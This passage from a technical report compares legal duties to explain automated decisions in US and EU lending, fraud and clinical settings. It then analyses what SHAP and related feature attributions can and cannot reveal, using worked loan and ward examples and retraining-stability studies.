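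A list of three contributing factors would meet only part of this test. It would show a clinician that respiratory rate raised the score, but not whether the model had been tested on similar patients or how often its alerts were wrong. The clinician also needs time to examine the basis of an alert, and may not have it in an emergency. This is partly why the 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption.

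Failing the test does not make software illegal, but the FDA can then regulate it as a device. A product the agency has cleared, such as eCARTv5, can be used legally without meeting the independent review condition. For such a product, the evidence submitted to the FDA matters more than whether the screen shows an attribution.

Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required developers that supply predictive models as part of federally certified electronic health record systems to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each model. These include its purpose, the uses to avoid, the data behind it, and measures of its accuracy and fairness. All of them describe the model as a whole, and the rule does not require an explanation of why one patient's score is high. In December 2025 the federal health-IT office proposed to remove these requirements, so hospitals can't assume that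 vendors will keep supplying the information.

In the EU, a model that predicts patient deterioration can be high-risk under the AI Act because it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. Articles 13 and 14 then require the provider to help clinicians interpret and oversee it. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III, so patients do not have that right when the model is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so those patients could have the right.

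### Who must explain what, and to whom

| Who explains | To whom | What they must explain | Role of feature attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lender, under ECOA and Regulation B | A person refused credit or given worse terms | The specific principal reasons, taken from factors actually scored or reviewed | Optional; the lender may use any method with results similar to either official example |
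| US bank, under Bulletin 2026-13 | Its managers and supervisors | How it develops, validates and monitors models; nothing enforceable | Not required |
| US bank using generative or agentic AI, under Bulletin 2026-54 | OCC examiners | How it controls the risks; explainability is one possible factor, and nothing is enforceable | Not required |
| Bank in Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Affected customers | Its use of AI, the data behind a denial, and how to correct errors | Not among the duties that Crosman describes |
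| EU lender or credit agency, under the GDPR | A person subject to a significant automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Not required; the Court suggested showing how different data would change the result |
| EU consumer lender, under the Consumer Credit Directive | A consumer whose assessment involved automated processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing | Not required |
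| Provider of a high-risk system, under AI Act Articles 13 and 14 | The staff who use or oversee it | What they need to interpret the output and override it | Not required; Article 14 mentions interpretation tools in general |
| EU lender, under AI Act Article 86 | A person whom the decision significantly affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not required |
| US bank filing a suspicious activity report | FinCEN and investigators | Who, what, when, where, why and how | Not required; the narrative must give facts |
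| US bank rejecting a claim under Regulation E | The customer who reported the transfer | Its findings, and the right to request the documents behind them | Not required |
| Maker of decision support software that is exempt from FDA device regulation | The clinician | The basis of each recommendation, in a form the clinician can review | Not required; could supply part of the basis |
| Developer of a certified US health record with its own predictive model | The system's users | The model's purpose, data, limits and performance, under requirements proposed for removal | Not required |

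## What mathematics says an attribution can and cannot tell an analyst

### One applicant, three references

In the worked loan example, high utilisation contributed 1.3 to the refused applicant's log odds and the recent missed payment contributed 1.1, both relative to a person with neither feature. The lender could instead compare the applicant with someone who also missed a payment but has low utilisation. That person's log odds are 0.8, below the cutoff of 1.2, so the lender would approve that person's loan. The gap is 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, and all of it is attributed to utilisation because the two people differ in nothing else. Compared with someone who has high utilisation but no missed payment, the gap is 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4, all attributed to the missed payment.

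| Reference, all approved | Gap | Utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Missed payment only | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| High utilisation only | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

The arithmetic is exact in every row, so a lender that wanted to name only one reason could justify choosing either feature. A feature that the applicant shares with the reference always contributes zero, because swapping a value for an identical one changes nothing. A credit reviewer therefore can't take a zero to mean that the feature did no harm. In the second row, the missed payment contributes zero, but the lender would have approved this applicant without it.

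A population reference averages such comparisons. Suppose that 60% of a lender's approved customers have neither feature, 30% have only a missed payment and 10% have only high utilisation. Weighting the rows by these shares gives utilisation 1.26 and the missed payment 0.80. At a second lender with the same model, the shares are 40%, 10% and 50%, which gives utilisation 0.68 and the missed payment 1.14. The leading reason changes from utilisation to the missed payment because more of the second lender's customers have high utilisation.

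The reviewer can still rely on the contributions to show how the difference between this applicant's score and a reference score splits across the features, but they have no definite meaning unless the reference is stated.

### Filling in absent features

When the reference is a population, there are two common ways to fill in a feature that the calculation treats as absent. Independent filling draws its value from the whole population, regardless of the applicant's other values. Conditional filling draws it only from people who match the applicant on the features already introduced. SHAP's original definition was conditional, as Nair and colleagues note, but conditional filling is slow to compute, and many later approximations fill in independently. The two methods give the same answer when features are unrelated.

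They differ, for example, on a model that receives card utilisation and a flag for recent cash advances but uses only utilisation. Its output is log odds of 1.0 if utilisation is high and 0 if it is low. Half the population has high utilisation, and half has taken a recent cash advance. Of those with a cash advance, 90% have high utilisation, compared with 10% of those without. The applicant has high utilisation and a recent cash advance.

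| Features introduced | Expected log odds, independent | Expected log odds, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cash advance | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| High utilisation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With independent filling, utilisation gets 0.5 and the cash advance gets 0. With conditional filling, the cash advance makes high utilisation likely, so it raises the expected log odds from 0.5 to 0.9 when it comes first. It adds nothing when it comes second, so its average over the two orders is 0.2, and utilisation gets the remaining 0.3.

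So the conditional version can attribute part of the score to a feature that has no effect on it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite two earlier papers that found large attributions to such features. A credit reviewer who copied the conditional list into a refusal letter might name cash advances as a reason, although US law requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored. A fraud reviewer who saw a red bar beside "new device" could not conclude that the model had used that feature. The list would still fairly describe which facts make a high score more likely.

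Independent filling avoids this error. A feature that the model ignores has an exact contribution of zero, so a validator who finds a clearly nonzero contribution can conclude that the model uses the feature. However, the calculation can create records of impossible borrowers. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating balance, limit and utilisation as one block. Nair and colleagues warn that the model is unreliable on such records because its training data contained nothing like them, yet the attribution still averages the model's output over them.

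One solution is to treat strongly correlated features as one. If the first two of three features move together, the calculation switches both at once and finds only two contributions, one for the pair and one for the third feature. The reviewer learns how much the pair contributed but not how much belongs to each member. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some theoretical support for this approach by proving that standard attributions can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed.

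### How Baseline Shapley selects the reasons for a refusal

Nair and colleagues' procedure, for which Wells Fargo later filed a patent application, compares the refused applicant *D* with a single approved reference person *A*, so it does not take replacement feature values from a population. It divides the difference in their log odds into one contribution per factor, where a factor may be a group of related features.

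If the model simply adds up its features, each contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the two people's values. An interaction complicates this. For two features with weights *b*₁ and *b*₂ and an interaction weight *b*₁₂, the first feature's contribution is

$$E_1=d_1\,(b_1+b_{12}\,m_2)$$

Here *d*₁ is the applicant's value for the first feature minus the reference person's, and *m*₂ is the average of the two people's values for the second feature.

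In the loan example, *b*₁ is 1.0 for utilisation and *b*₁₂ is 0.6. The applicant has high utilisation and both references below do not, so *d*₁ is 1. When the reference has neither feature, *m*₂ is 0.5 and utilisation's contribution is 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3. When the reference has only the missed payment, *m*₂ is 1 and the contribution is 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. Utilisation's contribution therefore depends on the reference person's payment record as well as their utilisation.

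A lender can switch three factors from the reference's values to the applicant's in six different orders. The change a factor makes gets a weight of one third when it switches first, one third when it switches last, and one sixth for each of the two cases where it switches second. Each additional factor doubles the number of model runs, so 20 factors need about a million. If the model contains only pairwise interactions, the lender can handle each of the 190 pairs separately with four runs, or 760 in total. The lender then ranks the contributions and reports the largest.

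The procedure works with any approved reference, so the lender still has to choose one. The nearest point on the approval boundary would show the applicant the smallest change sufficient for approval. Nair and colleagues object that the boundary is an estimate, and that a different reference for every applicant is hard to explain to customers. They also suggest looking for the nearest point by varying only the features an applicant can readily change.

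Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be an approved applicant near the cutoff, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it and show applicants where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues' argument seems right. If the reference had a 25-year credit history, a 10-year history would count against an applicant even if most approved customers had a shorter one.

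### When the notice omits the most useful correction

A better reference doesn't determine how to rank factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues with four adverse factors, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log odds, but neither adds anything alone. A delinquency (a seriously late payment) adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

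| Factor | Baseline Shapley contribution | Fall in log odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting utilisation alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. Suppose the cutoff is 6 above the reference and the applicant is at 9.5. Correcting utilisation would bring them to 5.5 and they would be approved, while correcting the delinquency would leave them at 6.5, still refused. If the lender's utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

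Ranking factors by the right-hand column instead could leave the largest cause of a refusal out of the notice. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with a different kind of interaction, in which the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, correcting one leaves the whole penalty in place, so the right-hand column would show zero for both. Baseline Shapley would give each factor half the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against the Shapley ranking in the first case but don't supply a general rule to replace it.

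The first case shows that a credit reviewer cannot assume the top-ranked factor is the best one to correct. The second shows that a factor may do harm even when correcting it alone would not help. The reviewer can still soundly report how the procedure divided the gap, and what happened when the lender corrected one named factor, or two together, and reran the model. These are different facts about the same refusal, and a short notice may not have room for both.

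### Why a contribution does not predict the effect of a small change

Analysts often use a feature's contribution to predict how the score would respond to a small change in that feature. For example, a reviewer who sees a positive contribution from utilisation might tell the applicant that lowering utilisation slightly would reduce the risk score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models, this inference can be no better than random guessing.

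The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. The first, completeness, is that the contributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of the reference. The second, linearity, is that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's contribution is what it would be if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks. LIME's coefficients need not add up to that difference, so the theorem does not cover LIME.

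The first assumption is that the reference population includes some people whose value for the feature lies outside the small range that interests the analyst. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple continuation outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

Now suppose an analyst has to decide from the attribution alone whether a model's score rises or falls within the range. Call the share of falling models that the analyst recognises the sensitivity, and the share of rising models the specificity, each taken in the worst case over all the models allowed. Then, for any rule the analyst might use,

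$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

An analyst who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, exactly on this limit.

The proof relies on being able to change the model far from the applicant. For example, an applicant has 50% utilisation, and half the reference population is at 10% and half at 90%. Two models use only utilisation, and both give log odds of −1 at 10%, 0 at 50% and 0 at 90%. The population average is −0.5 in both, so the applicant's utilisation contributes +0.5 in both. Between 40% and 60%, however, one model rises from −0.2 to 0.2 and the other falls from 0.2 to −0.2, so the two models imply opposite advice for the applicant despite the same contribution. Changing the values at 10% and 90% can produce any other contribution, including zero, without affecting either model's behaviour near the applicant.

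Bilodeau and colleagues state their second assumption for continuous models, so the theorem doesn't directly cover gradient-boosted trees, whose output changes in steps. But the two models above could also be step functions, so using trees doesn't avoid the problem in general.

This is a worst-case result, and real models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the contribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time under certain conditions. They also trained small neural networks on five standard tabular datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 cases per network, they changed one feature at a time and checked whether the attribution had predicted the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and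 simple gradients, which measure the slope at the person's own values, sometimes did much better on these datasets but also failed in many cases.

The result means that the reviewer's advice about utilisation isn't justified. A clinician can't infer from a positive contribution alone that a patient's score will fall if a slightly raised respiratory rate comes down a little, and a validator can't infer from a zero contribution that the model is insensitive to a feature. The contribution still correctly describes the difference from the reference.

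Some inferences about small changes remain sound. In a linear model, the attribution identifies the effect exactly. Many lenders constrain a model so that, for example, higher utilisation never lowers the predicted risk. The falling model above would then be impossible, and the reviewer would know the direction without the attribution. Otherwise, the analyst can test one specified change by running the model once more with the new value. Searching a range for any sensitivity takes many more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect it more than 90% of the time in an example with ten features and a limit on how steep the model can be.

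### Models with yes-or-no features

A feature with only two values needs a separate argument because it has no small range to study. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), Huang and Marques-Silva showed in 2024 that SHAP can misrank features in models with such features.

An invented ward score shows how a misranking can arise. Patients on oxygen always score 1, whatever their breathing rate. Patients not on oxygen score 2 if they breathe fast and −2 if they do not. The four kinds of patient are equally common, so the average score is 0.5.

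For a patient who is on oxygen and breathing fast, introducing oxygen first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, and introducing it second lowers the score from 1.5 to 1. These changes average to zero, so oxygen gets a contribution of zero. Fast breathing raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1.5 when it comes first and changes nothing when it comes second, so it gets 0.5, the entire gap between the starting score of 0.5 and the patient's score of 1.

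Yet for this patient, oxygen alone fixes the score at 1, and the breathing rate has no effect. If a clinician read the list, counted the breaths again and corrected a recording error, the score would stay the same. The attribution is correct as an average over the orders in which measurements can be introduced, but it is a wrong guide to which measurement decided this patient's score. To find that measurement, the clinician would need to hold one value fixed, vary the other and see whether the score changed.

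### Correlated features and retrained models

The results so far concern a single trained model. A validator may also want to know whether a ranking of features would survive retraining. Caraker and colleagues prove that if two features are strongly correlated, no ranking can have all three of the following properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
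- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete, meaning that it decides every pair. (This is a different property from the completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say income above the debt-to-income ratio, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But training can produce a model that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio, and the ranking is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the argument with the proof assistant Lean.

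The assumption is easiest to justify when two features are interchangeable in the data. For any model that relies on the first, there is then an equally accurate model that relies on the second, and a training procedure that treats the features alike is equally likely to produce either. In gradient-boosted trees, the feature that the first tree splits on takes much of the signal the two share, and later trees fit what is left. Under idealised conditions, the importance of the feature split on first is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation, or about 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In Caraker and colleagues' simulations, the ratio at that correlation was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula greatly overstates the effect. In a random forest, such as the retailer's fraud model, the trees don't build on one another and the two importances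 are nearly equal.

Two correlated features are equally likely to rank first only if they are interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues describe the order of a correlated pair as a coin flip, but in their own example, income and the debt ratio have different relationships with default, so one may well rank first more often.

The theorem also concerns importance averaged over many people, whereas a refusal letter is about one person. The same short argument would apply to a single applicant's list, but only if retraining reverses two of that applicant's contributions. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens and how often.

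Because of the theorem, a validator cannot infer from "this model relies more on income" that "income matters more for default". The theorem also undermines an audit that clears a training procedure of using a proxy for race because one trained model gave the proxy little importance. Claims about how much the lender's own model relies on income or the proxy remain sound.

### Averaging over retrained models, and its price

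Caraker and colleagues' remedy, called DASH, does not try to rank every pair of features. The lender trains, say, 25 models with different random seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results across models. If two features are interchangeable, their averages converge and the lender reports a tie. If one is more important across models, its average is higher. The deployed model and its predictions stay the same.

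The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. Let Δ be the average difference in their importance and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one retrained model to another. To get the order wrong no more than 5% of the time, the lender needs about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. Three are enough if Δ equals σ, but about 120 are necessary if Δ is 0.15σ. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, rankings from single models reversed the order of correlated features 18.7% of the time, and averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3.7%. Resampling the explanations of one model gave 18.8%, no improvement, because the disagreement comes from training and not from noise in the SHAP calculation.

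The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from the model that scored the applicant. If that model relied heavily on the debt ratio while most of the others relied on income, an averaged list could put the wrong reason first in the letter. A US lender must describe what it actually scored, so it couldn't simply substitute the averaged list. Caraker and colleagues recommend that anyone explaining a particular model report that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability. Averaging absolute values also removes the sign, so the result no longer shows whether a feature raised or lowered anyone's risk.

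A lender could avoid the mismatch by using the average of the 25 models' log odds as its actual score. Shapley values add up across models, so the average of the 25 signed contributions would then be an exact attribution for the score that led to the refusal, provided every calculation used the same reference. The lender would have to maintain 25 models instead of one, and the contributions of two correlated features might still be too close to separate.

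### Whether an explanation can reveal a wrong decision

An analyst may look at an attribution mainly to catch the model's mistakes. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) find in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that when a feature pushes the score in a direction that makes no sense, the analyst can rarely conclude from this that the decision is wrong, even if the analyst's intuition is correct.

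A refusal can be wrong in two ways. It may be wrong about the outcome, because the applicant would have repaid. Or it may be wrong about the risk, because the applicant's true probability of default, given the features the lender uses, is below the cutoff. In that case the lender has broken its own rule. A lender that accepts some risk of error will make mistakes of the first kind even with a perfect model.

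Suppose LIME's linear fit shows a model's estimate of risk falling as an applicant asks for a larger loan, and the reviewer rightly believes that a larger loan can only increase the risk. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the fit is close enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some case near the applicant's. A curve that never falls can approximate a falling line no better than a flat line does, which leaves a known minimum error. If LIME's line fits the model more closely than that, the model's estimate must fall somewhere as the loan grows, so it cannot match the true risk everywhere.

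The decision can be correct even when the slope is wrong. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with more than a 20% chance of default. The applicant's true risk is 30%, and the model estimates 28%. For a slightly larger loan, the true risk is 31%, and the model estimates 27%. The reviewer is right to find it odd that the estimate falls as the loan grows, but the refusal is correct because the true risk is above 20%.

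Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar result for counterfactual explanations, which show a nearly identical applicant who would have received the opposite decision. If the two applicants should be treated alike, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the denial. A third method, Anchors, finds conditions that are nearly sufficient for the model's decision in similar cases. If those conditions conflict with the analyst's own rule, this again shows only that there is a mistake somewhere among those cases.

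The proofs do not cover SHAP. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss one variant in a footnote and expect it to do worse, because it depends on the model's output for cases far from the applicant's. Bilodeau and colleagues exploit the same weakness.

The proofs concern what an odd explanation guarantees. An odd explanation can still be useful, because it may indicate that the model is somewhat more likely to be wrong in this case. A credit reviewer who has time to open only some of the files could reasonably start with those whose explanations look odd. But most models are wrong somewhere, so the reviewer needs other evidence before reversing a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of such evidence.

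Equally good models can disagree about the same applicant. If a lender retrains its model 100 times, and 70 versions refuse the applicant while 30 approve, at least 30% of the versions are wrong, whichever decision is right. This assumes that the data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer one version. Retraining therefore helps an analyst judge the decision as well as the ranking of reasons, though it doesn't show which versions are wrong.

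Another is an incorrect feature value. If the applicant can show that a recorded missed payment never happened, and the model approves the corrected record, the lender can uphold the refusal only by doubting its own model. An attribution may help the applicant choose which entries to check, but in Shanklin and colleagues' example it would have directed the applicant away from the entry most worth checking.

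The last is relevant information that the model never received. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more information makes no more mistakes on average than one with less. In practice the lender has no model that includes the new evidence, so someone has to judge how much it should change the decision. Fraud reviewers and clinicians do this routinely. A call in which the cardholder confirms the purchase can justify releasing a payment, and examining the patient can justify ending the response to an alert. An attribution bar of the wrong colour can justify making the call or examining the patient, but not releasing the payment or ending the response.

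## Computational tests: how often the stated reason changes

A lender can change an applicant's leading reason for refusal without changing the applicant's record. This can happen when the lender compares the applicant with different people, retrains the model, or replaces it with another type of model. Researchers can count how often the reason changes without involving reviewers or applicants. They keep the records fixed, change one thing, and compare the resulting lists of reasons. The results range from no changes to changes in most cases, partly because the researchers counted different things.

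### A different comparison group

Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect of the reference in a simulated credit bureau, where they knew every applicant's true chance of default. They ran the simulation five times, with 300,000 records each time. The features formed six groups: revolving credit (card balance, limit and utilisation), missed payments, file age, recent applications for credit, instalment debt, and public records. A gradient-boosted model refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. For 400 refusals in each run, they calculated Baseline Shapley contributions against 50 approved applicants just below the cutoff and averaged the results.

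They chose the 50 in two ways. One group was drawn at random from everyone in a narrow band below the cutoff, and the other was made up of the people in that band whom the model's trees treated most like the refused applicant. Switching from the random group to the similar group changed the leading factor for 32% of refused applicants. The most common change, from missed payments to revolving credit, affected 11% of applicants.

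Changing the model mattered much less than changing the references. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the same references and replaced the fitted model with the true log odds of default, the leading factor stayed the same for 93.2% of applicants. Models built with two other boosting packages gave the same leading factor as the original for 94% to 97% of applicants. A validator who compares software packages at length but accepts the default reference is therefore probably checking the wrong thing. The packages differed more on who would have been approved, and at least 13% of the original references would have failed under either alternative.

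One simulated applicant shows how the leading factor changes. The applicant has an account at least 90 days overdue, uses 53% of a card limit of about $31,000, and opened their oldest account more than 24 years ago.

| Feature group | Contribution, random references | Contribution, similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| File age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
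| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap in log odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references also use 53% of their limits on average, so the applicant's card debt looks ordinary beside theirs. Only 54% of them have missed a payment, and few have done so as seriously as the applicant has. The similar references have all missed payments, which makes the applicant's missed payments less unusual, but these references use only 27% of their limits. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large.

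When the applicant is compared with the random references, the second-largest reason for refusal would be a credit history of 24 years. The simulation is designed to make a short credit history less risky than a long one when utilisation is high, and the references' oldest accounts average under seven years. The contribution accurately reflects the model, but an applicant who read it in a letter would reasonably assume it was a mistake.

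The random group is closer to the first example in Regulation B's official comments, which uses the average for applicants who only just passed. A lender that preferred the similar group would have more to justify. The 32% comes from a simulation with strong interactions built in, so a lender would have to repeat the comparison to find the figure for its own applicants.

### What one fact adds to the risk estimate

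Sudjianto and Burakov also calculate a quantity for each applicant that does not depend on which approved applicants are chosen. It extends the weight of evidence, a traditional credit-scoring tool. To get the traditional value for low utilisation, an analyst divides the share of defaulters who had low utilisation by the share of repayers who had it, then takes the logarithm. Everyone with low utilisation gets the same value, whatever else is in their file.

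This can overstate how informative the fact is. In the simulation, utilisation below 20% had a traditional value of −1.71, which suggests much lower risk. Once the rest of the record was known, low utilisation added an average of only −0.49 for older files and −0.12 for files younger than four years. People with little card debt also tend to have few missed payments and few recent applications for credit, so the rest of the record already indicated most of the lower risk.

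Conditional weight of evidence measures only the addition. Let *p* be the probability of default given the full record, and *q* the probability given everything except the feature group in question. Then

$$W=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Suppose 10% of people who share all of an applicant's other characteristics default, and learning about the applicant's cards raises the estimate to 20%. Before, the odds of default were 1 to 9. Afterwards they are 1 to 4, which is 2.25 times as high. Since the natural logarithm of 2.25 is about 0.81, the card information adds 0.81 units of evidence for default.

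A credit reviewer could use this to judge how much a fact should worry them, but it is not a reason for refusal. The 10% figure applies to people who resemble the applicant in every other respect, and the lender may have refused most of them too. In a refusal letter, the lender has to explain why this applicant's score was worse than a passing score. The evidence also concerns actual default in a population, whereas the lender must report the factors its model scored.

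Conditional evidence can also miss a principal reason. If two columns record the same missed payment, a reviewer who knows one learns nothing from the other, so both get a value of zero, even though the missed payment could be what pushed the score over the cutoff. Partial overlaps are common. For refused applicants in the simulation, the separate values added up to between 0.74 and 0.88 on average, depending on the run, while the evidence in the whole record was between 1.39 and 1.58.

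For the applicant in the table, the conditional evidence is 2.01 for missed payments and 1.05 for revolving credit, so both point to higher risk. Revolving credit had seemed harmless with the random references.

A real lender would have to estimate these values. The better of the two main estimation methods in the simulation had a typical error of 0.17 for revolving credit and 0.18 for missed payments, small enough for the method to tell applicants apart. For instalment debt the typical error was 0.09, about as large as the differences the method was supposed to measure. Lenders also usually have repayment data only for people they accepted. When Sudjianto and Burakov restricted the population to accepted accounts, the values for currently refused applicants shifted by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for missed payments.

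### Retraining the same type of model

Caraker and colleagues simulated refusal letters to test how retraining affects the top reason. They generated 10,000 loan applications with eight features. Five were components of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity), with a correlation of 0.7, and the other three were uncorrelated. They trained 25 gradient-boosted models with different random seeds. Among the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason varied between models for 43.2%, and the top two reasons varied for 71.8%.

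The experiment shows that a random seed can change the wording of many letters, but 43.2% is not an estimate for real lenders. The figure appears to count every applicant for whom the 25 models did not all give the same reason, so one differing model would be enough. Two models picked at random would differ for fewer people. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, for 10.8% of refused applicants, and a lender that grouped related features would report both as insufficient income. Five of the eight features were also overlapping measures of income, which made instability unusually likely.

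The same researchers found no such problem in real data on 32,581 loans from the platform Lending Club. Three pairs of the 22 features were substantially correlated, including the borrower's age and length of credit history, with a correlation of 0.86. None of the pairs changed order of importance when the researchers retrained the model. Age was about three times as important as credit history, so retraining was unlikely to reverse their order.

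Correlation alone is therefore a poor predictor of order changes. In another simulation by Caraker and colleagues, income and the debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99, but their order changed in only 8% of comparisons. Income and credit score, with a correlation of 0.98, never changed order. Both rates are far below the 50% implied by the coin flip that the researchers describe.

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, used 30,000 credit card accounts from Taiwan, about 22% of which defaulted. They trained 100 gradient-boosted models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were about equally accurate, each ranking a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter roughly 78% of the time. For each model, Lin and Wang summed every feature's absolute SHAP values over all accounts and ranked the 79 features by the total.

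The top of the ranking hardly changed. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. A two-month payment delay in the latest month came second in 93. Lower positions varied more. The fourth-ranked feature was the latest payment amount in 49 models, the latest bill in 39 and the previous month's payment in five. In the middle of the ranking, a column showing whether the customer had used revolving credit in August 2005 took 25 different positions, between 15th and 61st.

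Lin and Wang also report an overall agreement score of 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. A validator could quote that score and miss the August column, because agreement on the many features near the top and bottom of the rankings outweighs disagreement in the middle.

These rankings cover the whole portfolio, so they are weak evidence of the reasons for any one person's score. The feature recording an eight-month payment delay in April 2005 came last in all 100 models. Only two of the 30,000 accounts had such a delay, so the feature could add very little to the portfolio total, however much it affected those two customers' scores. A feature in the unstable middle of the portfolio ranking may likewise be the main reason for a particular refusal. Lin and Wang sensibly warn against relying on unstable features in letters to customers, but a lender would have to check the stability of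 individual customers' lists to follow that advice.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Some of this increase would occur even if each pair were equally stable, because datasets with more features have more pairs and one unstable pair was enough to count. The survey also counted unstable pairs whether or not they were important enough to appear in anyone's list of reasons.

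The results of retraining experiments depend heavily on what the researchers leave to chance. In a dataset of tumour measurements, Caraker and colleagues first found that 162 of 435 feature pairs were unstable. The number fell to 102 when they evaluated every model on the same patients, so more than a third of the apparent instability came from explaining different patients. They also found that a common boosting program returns the same model whatever the seed if it does not sample rows or columns during training. A bank could switch off this sampling and report perfect stability, even though new data would still change the model. In the tumour dataset, the order of many pairs changed when the researchers kept the seed fixed but trained on different subsets of patients.

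Sampling in the explanation method seems to cause less instability than retraining the model. On the tumour data, Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network 20 times with Kernel SHAP, drawing a new reference sample of 50 cases each time, and 11% of feature pairs were unstable. With samples of 200, the share fell to 4%. When they instead explained 20 separately trained networks, the share was 87%.

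### Models that make the same decision

A lender that replaces its logistic regression with boosted trees will refuse many of the same people. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested whether the reasons also stay the same when a different model makes the same prediction. It used 24 datasets from 16 fields, including finance, healthcare and criminal justice. For each dataset, the study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, with three random seeds, and kept the test cases on which all five models predicted the same outcome, an average of 68.3%. Five models make ten pairs, so each case was compared ten times, and the study's 93,510 comparisons come from 9,351 cases.

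Each comparison measures how similarly two models rank the features for one case, from 1 for the same order to 0 for no relationship. In 35.4% of comparisons the score was below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement. Pairs of tree-based models averaged 0.68, and pairs of a tree-based model and logistic regression averaged 0.42. The models' top three features differed by at least one in 76.8% of comparisons, though this includes cases where the third and fourth features merely swapped places. In 8.0% of comparisons, the models had no top-three features in common.

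Boosted trees and logistic regression were compared on 200 people for whom they predicted the same income bracket from census data. The boosted trees relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mostly on years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a warning only in the explanation of the logistic regression.

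In this study, two models agree if they give the same yes-or-no answer, even if one estimates the risk of default at 55% and the other at 95%. It would not be surprising if their reasons differed in such a case. The study also used Tree SHAP to explain the tree-based models and Kernel SHAP to explain logistic regression, so part of the gap may come from the difference in methods. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five datasets, the gap in average agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The study attributes this to LIME, which fits a straight line to every model and so makes them look more alike. That effect and the use of a single method could each explain part of the drop.

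One experiment in the study probably compared each boosted model with a copy of itself, in which case it doesn't show whether retraining has an effect. The boosted models were trained on the same data with different seeds and agreed perfectly, probably because the default settings left nothing in the training random, as in the case Caraker and colleagues describe. Boosted trees and logistic regression disagreed substantially in 61.9% of comparisons, and Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model accounts for the whole difference. But neural networks in the same study, whose training starts from random values, disagreed substantially with one another in 34.4% of comparisons.

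Even so, a lender that switches to another type of model will probably give some applicants different reasons for the same refusal. Both sets of reasons may be correct, because each describes a different calculation.

### Tests with a known answer

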